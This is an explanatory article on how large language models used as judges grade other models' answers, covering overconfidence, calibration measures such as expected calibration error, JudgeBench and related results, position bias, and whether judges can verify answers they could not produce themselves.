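# Overconfident AI judges: why fluent wrong answers pass evaluation

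## What does it mean for an AI judge to be overconfident?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write replies to questions and instructions. An LLM judge is an LLM used to grade answers, usually ones that another model wrote. Developers use the grades to compare models, pick the best of several answers and train new models. A judge is overconfident when its confidence in its verdicts exceeds its accuracy, for instance when it reports 95% confidence in a set of verdicts but only 60% of them are right. Judges also accept wrong answers, and they are more likely to accept a wrong answer that reads well.

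### Why models grade models

The main reason for using AI judges is that expert grading takes so much time. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on real professional tasks, specialists compared work from their own occupation without knowing who or what had produced it. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Grading one long exam in a large university course takes hundreds of grader-hours, according to *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026). Models are far cheaper. In *PaperBench* (2025), where AI systems try to replicate published AI research, a judge running on OpenAI's o3-mini marked a whole submission for about $66.

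This matters because simple programs can't do all the grading. A program can grade a multiple-choice question by checking the answer against a key, but much of what people ask chatbots has no single right wording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) noted that rule-based programs for grading such questions are extremely hard to write, and that older metrics, which measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text, don't work either. The paper's judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, wrote out its reasons and agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. By the end of 2025, *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) described using LLMs as judges as ubiquitous.

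AI judges can grade some tasks well. On a computer-vision exam that 570 students sat, the best set-up in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* was off by an average of 1.64 points out of 35, while two human graders differed from each other by 2.61. The automated grader in *GDPval* agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. But agreement with people is a reliable measure of accuracy only if the people grade accurately, so it is a poor way to detect a judge's errors on questions that the people also get wrong.

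### One answer at a time, or two

In single grading, the judge sees a question and one candidate answer, and returns a score or an accept/reject verdict. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better or correct one.

Scoring each answer separately scales more easily than comparing answers in pairs, but the scores can be too coarse to separate the answers. Ten models need ten sets of scores, while comparing every pair of models takes 45 pairings, and a hundred models take 4,950. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a GPT-5 judge could use any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them, so two thirds of the comparisons between answers to the same prompt ended in a tie. On 7,000 matched pairs, asking the same judge to compare the answers directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. Its agreement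 with the reference labels, counting each tie as a coin flip, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%.

In pairwise comparison, the order of the answers can decide the result. When Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 returned the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and an early Claude model only 24%. The usual precaution, called a position swap, is to run the comparison twice with the answers in opposite order and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. A pairwise verdict is also purely relative, so an answer can win even when both are wrong.

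Either format can include a reference answer, which the judge treats as the standard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends one particularly for factual tasks, where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. A reference-free judge sees only the question and the candidate answer. To tell whether the answer is correct, it has to solve the problem, recall the fact or find the flaw in the reasoning. If it can't do any of these, it has little to go on except how the answer reads.

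### Correct, fluent and plausible

A judge's verdict can depend on whether an answer follows the instruction, whether it is correct, or whether it reads well. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether judges can tell correct answers from subtly wrong ones, argues that a judge should apply these criteria in that order. Its example is the question "What is the capital of Spain?" The reply "1+1=2" is true but ignores the question, so it should lose to "Barcelona", which is wrong but addresses the question. "Madrid" should then beat "Barcelona" even if it is clumsily written. Style should matter only when both answers follow the instruction and are correct.

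The top of that ranking is debatable, since "Barcelona" could mislead a reader, while "1+1=2" would only puzzle them. The ranking also suits some tasks better than others (in a poem, style is most of the point). For factual and expert work, the important part is that correctness outranks style, which seems hard to dispute.

Fluency is how well an answer reads, including its grammar, organisation, formatting, detail and assured tone, whether or not it is true. Plausibility is how likely the answer looks to be correct to a reader who has not checked it. A well-written essay on why the Moon is hollow is fluent but not very plausible, while a misspelt one-line guess can be plausible without being fluent. Still, fluency often makes an answer seem more plausible, because detail and order look like signs of knowledge.

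In an invented example, someone asks whether water boils at a higher or lower temperature on top of a mountain. One answer is just "Lower. less air pressure". Another is "Water boils at a higher temperature at altitude. Because the air is thinner, the water must absorb more heat before its vapour can escape. This is why pasta and potatoes take noticeably longer to cook in the mountains." The longer answer is wrong, but it is better written, offers a mechanism, and ends with a true fact. Food does take longer to cook in the mountains, because the boiling water is cooler. A reader who knows no physics but has heard that potatoes cook more slowly there may well prefer the wrong answer.

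Something similar happened in the paper that popularised LLM judges. As an example of a judge's written reasons, Zheng and colleagues printed GPT-4's comparison of two answers about how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. The first answer needlessly repeated the phrase "increasing the money supply". The second gave three numbered examples, one of which claimed that interest rates on mortgages and car loans may go up when the Fed buys bonds. Purchases normally lower these rates. According to the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions* on its 2011–12 programme of buying longer-term government bonds, the purchases should push down longer-term rates, including mortgage rates. GPT-4 preferred the second answer and called it "relevant and accurate". The preference is easy to defend because the first answer was worse, but GPT-4 was wrong to call the second accurate.

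Tan and colleagues warn that as questions get harder, human graders may also favour answers that seem more plausible or are simply longer. This is one reason a judge's agreement with human preferences does not show that it can recognise a correct answer.

### Where the confidence number comes from

Confidence is the probability a judge assigns to its own verdict. Researchers obtain it in three main ways, and *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests all three on the same answer pairs.

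The simplest way to get an AI judge's confidence is to ask for it. For example, a prompt can tell the judge to select the better output and add a confidence score from 0 to 100. Most papers call this score "verbalised confidence"; "stated confidence" means the same.

Another way to measure a judge's confidence is to repeat the judgement and count the votes. A language model's output is partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random, so the same prompt can yield different verdicts. Tian and colleagues ran each comparison ten times at a temperature of 0.7, took the majority verdict, and used its share of the votes as the confidence, so eight votes out of ten meant 80% confidence.

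Or one can read the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. A model produces text in small units called tokens, and before each one it calculates a raw score for every token it might write next. If the verdict is a single letter, A or B, with raw scores l_A and l_B, the probability of A is

p(A) = e^(l_A) / (e^(l_A) + e^(l_B))

and p(B) is the remainder. The confidence is whichever is larger. When A's raw score is 2 points above B's, the confidence in A is about 88%. At 7 points it is 99.9%.

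These methods can give very different numbers for the same verdict. Landesberg compared two of them on 490 pairs. Where the token probabilities put at least 80% on answer A, they averaged 98%, but A was the better answer in 61% of those pairs. When the judge was asked to state the probability that A was better, the stated probabilities of at least 80% averaged 88%, and A was better in 76% of those pairs. Both methods were overconfident, the token probabilities by 37 percentage points and the stated probabilities by 12.

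Part of the explanation is that many judges write out their reasoning before their verdict, so the final letter only repeats a conclusion they have already reached. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the probability on the verdict had a median of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998 across 279 responses. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) likewise reports values above 0.999 when judges return their verdicts in a structured data format. Because these probabilities barely vary, they cannot be used to tell a reliable verdict from a guess.

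Token probabilities also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held a set of models' answers to factual questions fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. Token probabilities are also getting harder to obtain. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and Google's Gemini models stopped with version 3.1 Pro.

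Voting across repeated runs also fails when a model has a fixed misconception, because the model will repeat the same wrong answer every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, had models answer the same questions repeatedly, including questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science problems. Agreement across runs was at least 0.8 on 77% of the GPQA entries, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong.

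Stated confidence has long had the worst reputation of the three because it clusters on round numbers and runs too high. That reputation may be out of date. Hsiao found stated confidence the better signal on recent GPT models, although the tests covered summaries, faithfulness to a source and general helpfulness, not mathematics or code. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) also offers some evidence that it is informative. The paper examined the internal workings of Google's Gemma 3 27B as the model rated its own answers, and found that the stated figure drew on information that the token probabilities did not contain. The finding applies only partly to AI judges, because the model was rating its own trivia answers rather than judging someone else's proof.

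### Calibration, and how to measure it

A judge is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, though its confidence doesn't help identify the mistakes. A judge that is right 90% of the time but always reports 100% confidence is accurate but overconfident.

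The standard measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_i / N) × |accuracy_i − confidence_i|

Here n_i is the number of verdicts in bin i, N is the total number, and the sum runs over all the bins. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts, 60 at 95% confidence and 40 at 70%.

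| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 0.35 | 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.21 + 0.02 = 0.23, or 23 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from the verdicts at 95% confidence, which a user would be most inclined to accept unchecked. These verdicts are slightly less accurate than the ones at 70%.

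ECE ignores the direction of the error, so an underconfident judge can have the same ECE as an overconfident one. It also depends on where one draws the bins. If 38 of the 40 verdicts at 70% in the example were right, the judge would be overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and its ECE would be 0.31. Pooling all 100 verdicts in a single bin would make the two errors partly cancel. Average confidence would be 85% and accuracy 74%, so the ECE would drop to 0.11. Bins a tenth wide, which Radharapu and colleagues use, are only a convention.

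How confidence is measured matters at least as much. Tian and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, got 64% of their comparisons right whether they asked for its confidence or counted votes, but its ECE was 18 points for stated confidence and 35 for votes. If all of that larger error was overconfidence, close to 99% of the votes agreed on average. The older GPT-4o did poorly with all three methods, with an ECE of 39 points for stated confidence, 47 for votes and 45 for token probabilities. The direction of the error can also change with the method. In tests by Radharapu and colleagues, stated confidence was generally too high, while vote counts could be too low for judges from the Qwen family and too high for judges from the Llama family. An ECE of 20 points is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how the confidence was measured.

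### Counting the mistakes

Many judges return a verdict without a confidence level, so the useful measures for them count errors. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and the true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts. In an early test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 called a wrong answer to a mathematics question correct in 14 of 20 trials, a false-positive rate of 70%. The rate fell to 6 in 20 when the prompt told the judge to reason step by step, and to 3 in 20 when the prompt included a reference answer.

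One needs to know how often a judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, because a judge that accepts everything has a perfect true-positive rate. One also needs to know how hard the questions are. Consider a judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. On easy questions, where 90% of the candidate answers are correct, its verdicts are right about 92% of the time, and fewer than one in twenty of the answers it accepts are wrong. On hard questions, where only 30% of the candidate answers are correct, about half of the answers the same judge accepts are wrong.

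Raw agreement between two graders can also make a judge look better than it is. If 90% of answers are correct, a judge that approves every answer without reading it agrees with a perfect grader 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The judge that approves everything gets a kappa of 0. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, a GPT-5.5 judge had nearly the same raw agreement, matching the majority view of three human annotators in 90.8% of cases, but its kappa was 0.857.

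### A high score is not a confident verdict

Quality scores and confidence ratings are easy to confuse because they often share a scale. Landesberg's single-grading prompt asks the judge to rate an answer's quality with one whole number from 0 to 100 and no explanation. Hsiao also asks for a number from 0 to 100, but to show how confident the judge is in a verdict of true or false. A 90 means a very good answer under Landesberg's prompt, but under Hsiao's it can accompany a verdict of "false" and mean the judge is almost certain that the answer fails.

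A judge can give a wrong answer 9 out of 10 without stating any confidence. Strictly speaking, that verdict is not overconfident, and ECE does not apply, because there is no stated probability to compare with the judge's accuracy. But it is still a false positive once someone sets a pass mark, and whoever reads the score will probably take it as an assurance. A judge might also accept the same wrong answer with 55% confidence. That is still an error, but the low confidence is a warning, and a careful user could send the case to a human expert. The worst combination is a wrong answer with both a high score and high confidence, because neither number gives anyone a reason to look again.

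## How accurate are judges on hard questions, and how sure are they?

The best-known test of judges on hard questions is JudgeBench, which Tan and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. GPT-4o identified the correct answer in 57% of the pairs, and by autumn 2026 GPT-6 Astra did so in 93%. It is harder to say whether the judges' confidence has become equally trustworthy, partly because the main study of it used a scoring rule that makes judges look more overconfident than they are.

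### How to build a hard pair

JudgeBench takes its questions from existing tests that have an answer key or an automatic check. It has 154 college-level knowledge questions in subjects such as physics and law, 98 reasoning puzzles, 56 competition mathematics problems and 42 programming problems.

Tan and colleagues put each question to GPT-4o several times and graded the answers. They kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one for each. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Using one model for both answers also keeps the style similar. If two models had written them, a judge could have scored well by preferring the better writer.

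A correct answer can fail an automatic check because of its formatting, and a judge might pick the answer marked correct just by noticing the other's odd format. So the team had GPT-4o-mini mark every answer again and dropped those on which the two checks disagreed.

The method can lower a judge's score when the judge wrote the answers itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 64.3% of the pairs built from GPT-4o's answers right, but only 44.8% of 270 pairs built the same way from its own. GPT-4o did no better on Claude's pairs (53.9%) than on its own (56.6%), probably because Claude's wrong answers were harder to spot.

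### Why guessing scores 25%

JudgeBench shows a judge each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. The judge gets credit if it prefers the correct answer both times, or prefers it once and calls a tie the other time. If it prefers a different answer each time, the pair counts as wrong.

A judge that tosses a coin for every verdict is right in both answer orders for only ½ × ½ = 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero. A guesser can score 50% only by guessing once per pair and keeping that guess when the order changes. Tan and colleagues nevertheless treat 50% as the random baseline and describe GPT-4o's 50.9% with a basic prompt as no better than guessing.

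That seems too harsh. A better check is to compare how many pairs a judge gets right in both orders with how many it gets wrong in both orders, since a judge that guesses should have about as many of each. In a 2026 study, the slightly newer GPT-4.1 was right in both orders on 58% of pairs, wrong in both orders on only about 15%, and contradicted itself on 26%. It could often identify the correct answer, but the order of the answers affected its verdicts too much.

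### From GPT-4o to GPT-6

GPT-4o scored 56.6% at best in 2024, using a prompt that had it write its own answer before judging. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at low effort and 80.9% at high effort. At high effort, it judged all 42 programming pairs correctly but only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs, where extra thinking can't supply a missing fact.

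Many of the 2026 results come from two papers about Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Both papers also include results from ordinary LLM judges for comparison. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) comes from Carnegie Mellon University and had funding from a US government agency and free usage credits from OpenAI. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) comes from Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. None of these researchers works for TypeSafe, and neither paper reports flattering results for Jev on hard questions.

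For their main accuracy figures, Li and colleagues showed each judge each pair of answers once, so guessing would score 50%. They also report how often each judge was right in both orders, which is close to JudgeBench's own rule.

| Judge | Right in one order | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.7% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 68.3% |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 74.0% |
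| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 91.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | 92.9% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 92.9% on the measure where GPT-4o scored 56.6%. The gap between the columns shrinks from 13 points for GPT-4.1 to almost nothing for GPT-6, because GPT-6 changed its verdict on fewer than 1% of pairs when the order within the pair was reversed.

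Subramanian averaged each judge's probabilities over both orders, so a guesser would again score 50%. Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning got 94.7%. GPT-5.6 got 93.1% with reasoning and 84.4% without. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, got 70.1%, and 14 decision models of Jev's type ranged from 66.6% to 84.6%. People who grade answers by the million tend to use cheap judges, and some of these miss about three hard pairs in ten.

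The very high scores may be inflated, because JudgeBench has been public since 2024 and newer models could have trained on its questions. Li and colleagues report that GPT-6 scored 88.2% on 400 correctness pairs from another collection, covering science, mathematics, code and instructions with checkable constraints. That is still far ahead of anything available in 2024, but it means GPT-6 misjudged roughly one pair in eight.

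### When the answer key is in doubt

A judge that scores 93% disagrees with the answer key on only 24 of the 350 pairs, so even a few bad labels would matter. Li and colleagues therefore had a team member re-mark every JudgeBench pair on which Jev or GPT-6 disagreed with the key, without seeing the official label or the judges' verdicts. A language model then marked the same pairs, and an author settled any case where the two differed.

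Jev and GPT-6 gave different verdicts on 69 pairs. The human marking favoured GPT-6 on 57 of them, Jev on one, and neither on 11. So GPT-6 leads Jev because it judges better, and the official labels slightly understate its lead.

Humans reviewed the 24 JudgeBench questions on which GPT-6 disagreed with the answer key. The paper's counts add up to five confirmed mistakes, two cases where the reviewers sided with GPT-6, and 17 where they could not pick a winner, often because both answers seemed acceptable. JudgeBench may therefore be close to its limit as a test for the best judges, since most of the remaining errors are ambiguous cases.

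Members of the research team re-marked only a small number of pairs. These included only seven on which both judges agreed with the key. The team confirmed the label on five of the seven and found no clear winner on the other two. Still, clear labelling errors look too rare to explain why GPT-4o did so badly in 2024.

### Fourteen judges and three measures of confidence

Tian and colleagues ran 14 models on the 350 pairs. They report stated confidence and vote counts for all 14, and token probabilities for eight. The table gives ECE in percentage points; lower is better.

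| Judge | Accuracy, stated | ECE, stated | Accuracy, votes | ECE, votes | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 78.9% | 13.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1 | 85.4% | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 | 76.0% | 18.5 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 65.7% | 27.3 | 67.7% | 18.1 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 64.3% | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 63.1% | 34.9 | 34.5 |
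| R1-Distill-Llama | 59.7% | 31.0 | 71.7% | 15.1 | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.7% | 32.7 | 56.0% | 42.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 49.7% | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.7% | 36.2 | 50.6% | 47.9 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% | 47.4 | 42.9% | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.4% | 30.5 | 52.6% | 14.4 | – |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.9% | 57.0 | 28.3% | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 19.4% | 68.9 | 64.6 |

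We can estimate each judge's average confidence from its accuracy and ECE. If a judge is overconfident in every confidence bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. GPT-4o's average stated confidence would then be 49.7 + 39.3 = 89%. The true average can't be higher, and it is lower only if GPT-4o was underconfident in some bins.

The same sum is between 88% and 91% for eight of the 14 models, although their accuracy ranges from 42% to 77%. These judges seem to report roughly 90% confidence regardless of their accuracy. The more accurate ones have a lower ECE mainly because their accuracy is closer to 90%.

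Counting votes made calibration look worse for nine of the models. It made DeepSeek-R1's calibration look better and also raised its accuracy. The two R1-Distill models, which were trained on R1's outputs, improved as well.

This may be because R1 reasons through the problem differently on each run. Its runs sometimes disagree, which lowers the reported confidence on hard pairs and lets the majority vote correct some errors. GPT-4o gained nothing from voting, presumably because it repeated its mistakes. But the pattern doesn't hold for all reasoning models, because o3-mini's calibration got slightly worse.

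The paper also proposes a calibration measure called TH-Score. The scores are best ignored because the paper's tables are inconsistent about which model has which score. For example, the values for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 are swapped between tables.

### How much of the gap is overconfidence?

Mistral Nemo's accuracy of 20% is well below the 50% expected from picking one answer at random for each pair. This is probably because Tian and colleagues followed JudgeBench's rule of counting inconsistent verdicts as wrong. GPT-4o's 49.7% fits this explanation, since Tan and colleagues found a very similar 50.9% under that rule with a basic prompt. Replies in the wrong format may have lowered some scores further.

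Counting a judge as correct only when it is right in both orders is a reasonable way to measure accuracy, but it distorts measures of calibration. Suppose a judge reports 80% confidence in every verdict and 80% of its verdicts are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If its errors in the two orders are independent, it will be right both times on only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, and its expected calibration error (ECE) will be 16 points.

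Without ties, a judge's accuracy on single verdicts equals the share of pairs it gets right both times plus half the share on which it contradicts itself. That accuracy is highest if all the judge's failures were contradictions. GPT-4o's would then be (100 + 49.7) / 2, or about 75%, still 14 points below its estimated confidence of 89%. For Mistral Nemo, the gap would be at least 34 points. Both judges were clearly overconfident if those estimates of confidence are right.

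The evidence that the stronger models are overconfident is much weaker. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on single verdicts could have been as high as 82%, which is also its estimated average confidence. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B could also have been almost perfectly calibrated on average. This best case is unlikely, since the models probably chose the wrong answer in both orders on some of the items they failed, but the published figures don't rule it out.

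GPT-4.1 gave contradictory verdicts on 26.3% of pairs in tests by Li and colleagues. If it did so equally often here, about 76% of its single verdicts were right, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy would fall from 26 points to about 13. By this rough estimate, the scoring rule may account for half of GPT-4.1's apparent overconfidence.

Another problem is that the prompt has the judge choose the "better" output without mentioning correctness. On a mathematics question with one right answer, the better output should be the correct one, so I would not give this much weight by itself.

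The order of the reply's parts probably matters more. The prompt's format puts the verdict first, then the confidence, then an explanation, so a model that doesn't reason before replying gives its verdict and confidence before it has worked through the problem.

Radharapu and colleagues had judges reason before giving a verdict. On JudgeBench, they measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.5 points for the stated confidence of a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge. Tian and colleagues reported 47.4 points for a Llama model of the same size. The difference suggests that the set-up matters a lot.

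### Hard questions make confident judges look worse

JudgeBench leaves out every question that GPT-4o answered correctly on every attempt. This selection alone would make some judges look overconfident. A judge that always reports 90% confidence is well calibrated on a test where it gets 90% right, but badly overconfident on one where it gets 60% right.

Radharapu and colleagues ran the same eight judges on JudgeBench and on RewardBench, a collection of mostly easier comparisons covering chat, safety, code and reasoning. The ECE of stated confidence ranged from 11 to 26 points on JudgeBench and from 1 to 8 points on RewardBench. A small Llama model fine-tuned for judging had the largest drop, from 26 points to less than 1. The researchers explain that the judges are right more often on RewardBench, so their usual high confidence is closer to their actual accuracy.

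Vote counts did not always follow this pattern. For a Qwen judge fine-tuned in the same way, the ECE from majority votes was 11 points on JudgeBench and 25 on the easier test.

This is a reason to be wary of any single figure for a model's overconfidence. The problem still matters, though, because a judge that reports 90% confidence on both easy and hard questions doesn't help anyone find its mistakes.

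### Are current models better calibrated?

The strongest recent judges are much better at signalling doubt, but a highly accurate judge can still be very confident when it is wrong. Li and colleagues asked each judge for the probability of each answer and examined the errors made with at least 90% confidence. On JudgeBench, these made up 25% of GPT-6's errors (about six pairs) and 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's (about 30 pairs).

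AUROC measures how well a judge's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 scored 0.91, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.77 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.63. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.54, so its confidence barely helps to find its mistakes.

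Swapping the order of two answers gives evidence of overconfidence that doesn't depend on the answer key. If a judge prefers A in one order and B in the other, one of the verdicts must be wrong, assuming one answer really is better. Li and colleagues counted how many of these reversals on JudgeBench and RewardBench began with a verdict at 90% confidence or more. None of GPT-6's 23 reversals did, compared with 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 64% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

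Subramanian reports ECE for current models, pooled over several sets of answer pairs and calculated from single verdicts, which avoids the both-orders problem. Jev 1.14 had the lowest ECE, at 1.9 points, followed by GPT-5.6 with reasoning (3.8), Claude Haiku 5.5 (5.6), GPT-5.6 without reasoning (7.5) and Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning (8.7). These figures are far below those for 2024 models on JudgeBench, but the pool includes easier material, and the reasoning models were not given all the same tests as the others. Opus, the most accurate judge on JudgeBench, had the highest ECE of these five, though ECE alone can't show whether it was too sure or not sure enough.

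Newer models are not better calibrated on every task. Hsiao had ten models check whether statements were faithful to a source text, using 2,700 examples from nine datasets. With a standard prompt, the calibration error was 12.7 points for GPT-5.4, 10.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and only 8.0 for the older GPT-4o. GPT-4o's calibration error was 39.3 in the tests by Tian and colleagues. Hsiao used bins of equal size rather than equal width, but that can't plausibly explain a fivefold difference. The task and the scoring seem to matter more than the model.

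Warning the judge in the prompt that it had been overconfident cut the error by about four points on average. This suggests that much of the original error was overconfidence.

### What happens on ordinary questions?

None of these tests is a random sample of what people ask chatbots. The closest is a set of comparisons that Radharapu and colleagues took from LM Arena, where people put their own questions to two models and vote for the better reply. Across their eight judges, the ECE of stated confidence ranged from 9 to 22 points, nearly as high as on JudgeBench, although the questions were not selected to be hard.

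However, accuracy here means agreement with a human vote. A judge that is 90% sure of the correct answer will look overconfident if voters preferred the wrong one, or if the two replies were about equally good.

Bad labels can also make a judge look miscalibrated on factual questions. Li and colleagues tested judges on HaluEval, a collection of short answers that the judge checks against supplied evidence. On 240 of these answers, GPT-6 had an ECE of 12.3 points. The team then rechecked the cases where GPT-6 or Jev disagreed with the official labels and corrected 28 labels. GPT-6's ECE fell to 1.0, so almost all of its apparent miscalibration had come from labeling errors. The corrected figure is probably slightly too low, because the team barely checked the answers where both judges agreed with the official labels.

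In the most worrying result, Li and colleagues asked three judges to find factual errors in 200 longer, general chatbot responses using only their own knowledge. Human annotators had marked half of the responses as containing false or invented facts. GPT-5.4, which got 91% of JudgeBench pairs right, agreed with the annotators on only 56% of these responses, while its average confidence was 96%. GPT-4.1 mini and Jev did no better. For all three judges, confidence did not help distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones.

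Nobody re-marked this sample, and the short-answer part of the same collection had many bad labels, so GPT-5.4's true accuracy may well be higher. But about 80 of the 200 labels would have to be wrong for its accuracy to match its confidence. The result also comes from one small dataset, and the paper did not run GPT-6 on it. Still, the judge had to grade factual prose one answer at a time without a reference answer, which is much closer to everyday use than choosing between two solutions to a logic puzzle.

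A second judge may not catch these confident mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev with three inexpensive LLM judges on material that people had graded, including essays, dialogues and chemistry answers. Where Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human grade, the other judges gave the same verdict as Jev 96% of the time. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. Some of these disagreements may reflect different grading conventions rather than errors, since the judges tended to give lower ratings than people did. But on JudgeBench, where the answers are checkable, a much stronger second judge, GPT-6, was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that Jev got wrong.

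## Can a model reliably judge an answer it could not have produced?

GPT-6 may have caught most of Jev's mistakes because it could solve more of the problems. If judging depends on being able to solve the problem, judges are least reliable on the questions where people most need help. A judge might still recognize a correct answer it couldn't have produced, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. This seems to hold for some mathematics and for simple facts. On expert finance questions, however, GPT-4o was good at picking the correct answer when it could answer the question itself, and poor at it when it couldn't.

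### Why checking should be easier than solving

Filling in a Sudoku takes much longer than checking a finished one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to long arguments. A model has to find a whole chain of steps from the premises to the conclusion to write an argument, but only has to check whether each step follows to judge one. It might therefore recognise a correct solution that it could never have found.

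A model can reliably judge an answer it could not have produced only when the answer contains something to check. If an answer just names the year a treaty was signed, there are no steps to follow, so the judge has to know the year already. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared solving and checking on nine sets of problems. Sudoku, logic problems and school mathematics were relatively easy to check. For general knowledge and specialist science, checking an answer took essentially the same knowledge as producing it.

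### A test with finance professionals

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether a model's ability to judge an answer depends on its ability to solve the question. Analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a question set by Zheng and colleagues.

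Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers. The team collected three human grades for each answer, and an answer failed if any part was wrong. They dropped the 14% of answers that got no clear verdict from the graders. Five of the six models then served as judges, so the researchers already knew which questions each judge had answered correctly. GPT-4o got 68% of the finance questions right, and Yi 1.5 34B only 36%.

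In the pairwise test, the judges chose between a correct and a wrong answer to the same question. They judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. Their instructions were to consider only correctness. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each judge and the human graders. "Own" means the judge's own answer served as the reference.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own | Could answer: human | Could not: no reference | Could not: own | Could not: human |
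|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on questions it couldn't. If there were no ties, this would mean it picked the correct answer in about 89% and 65% of pairs. Phi-4 fell to −0.08, with a margin of error of 0.09, so it did about as well as a coin toss.

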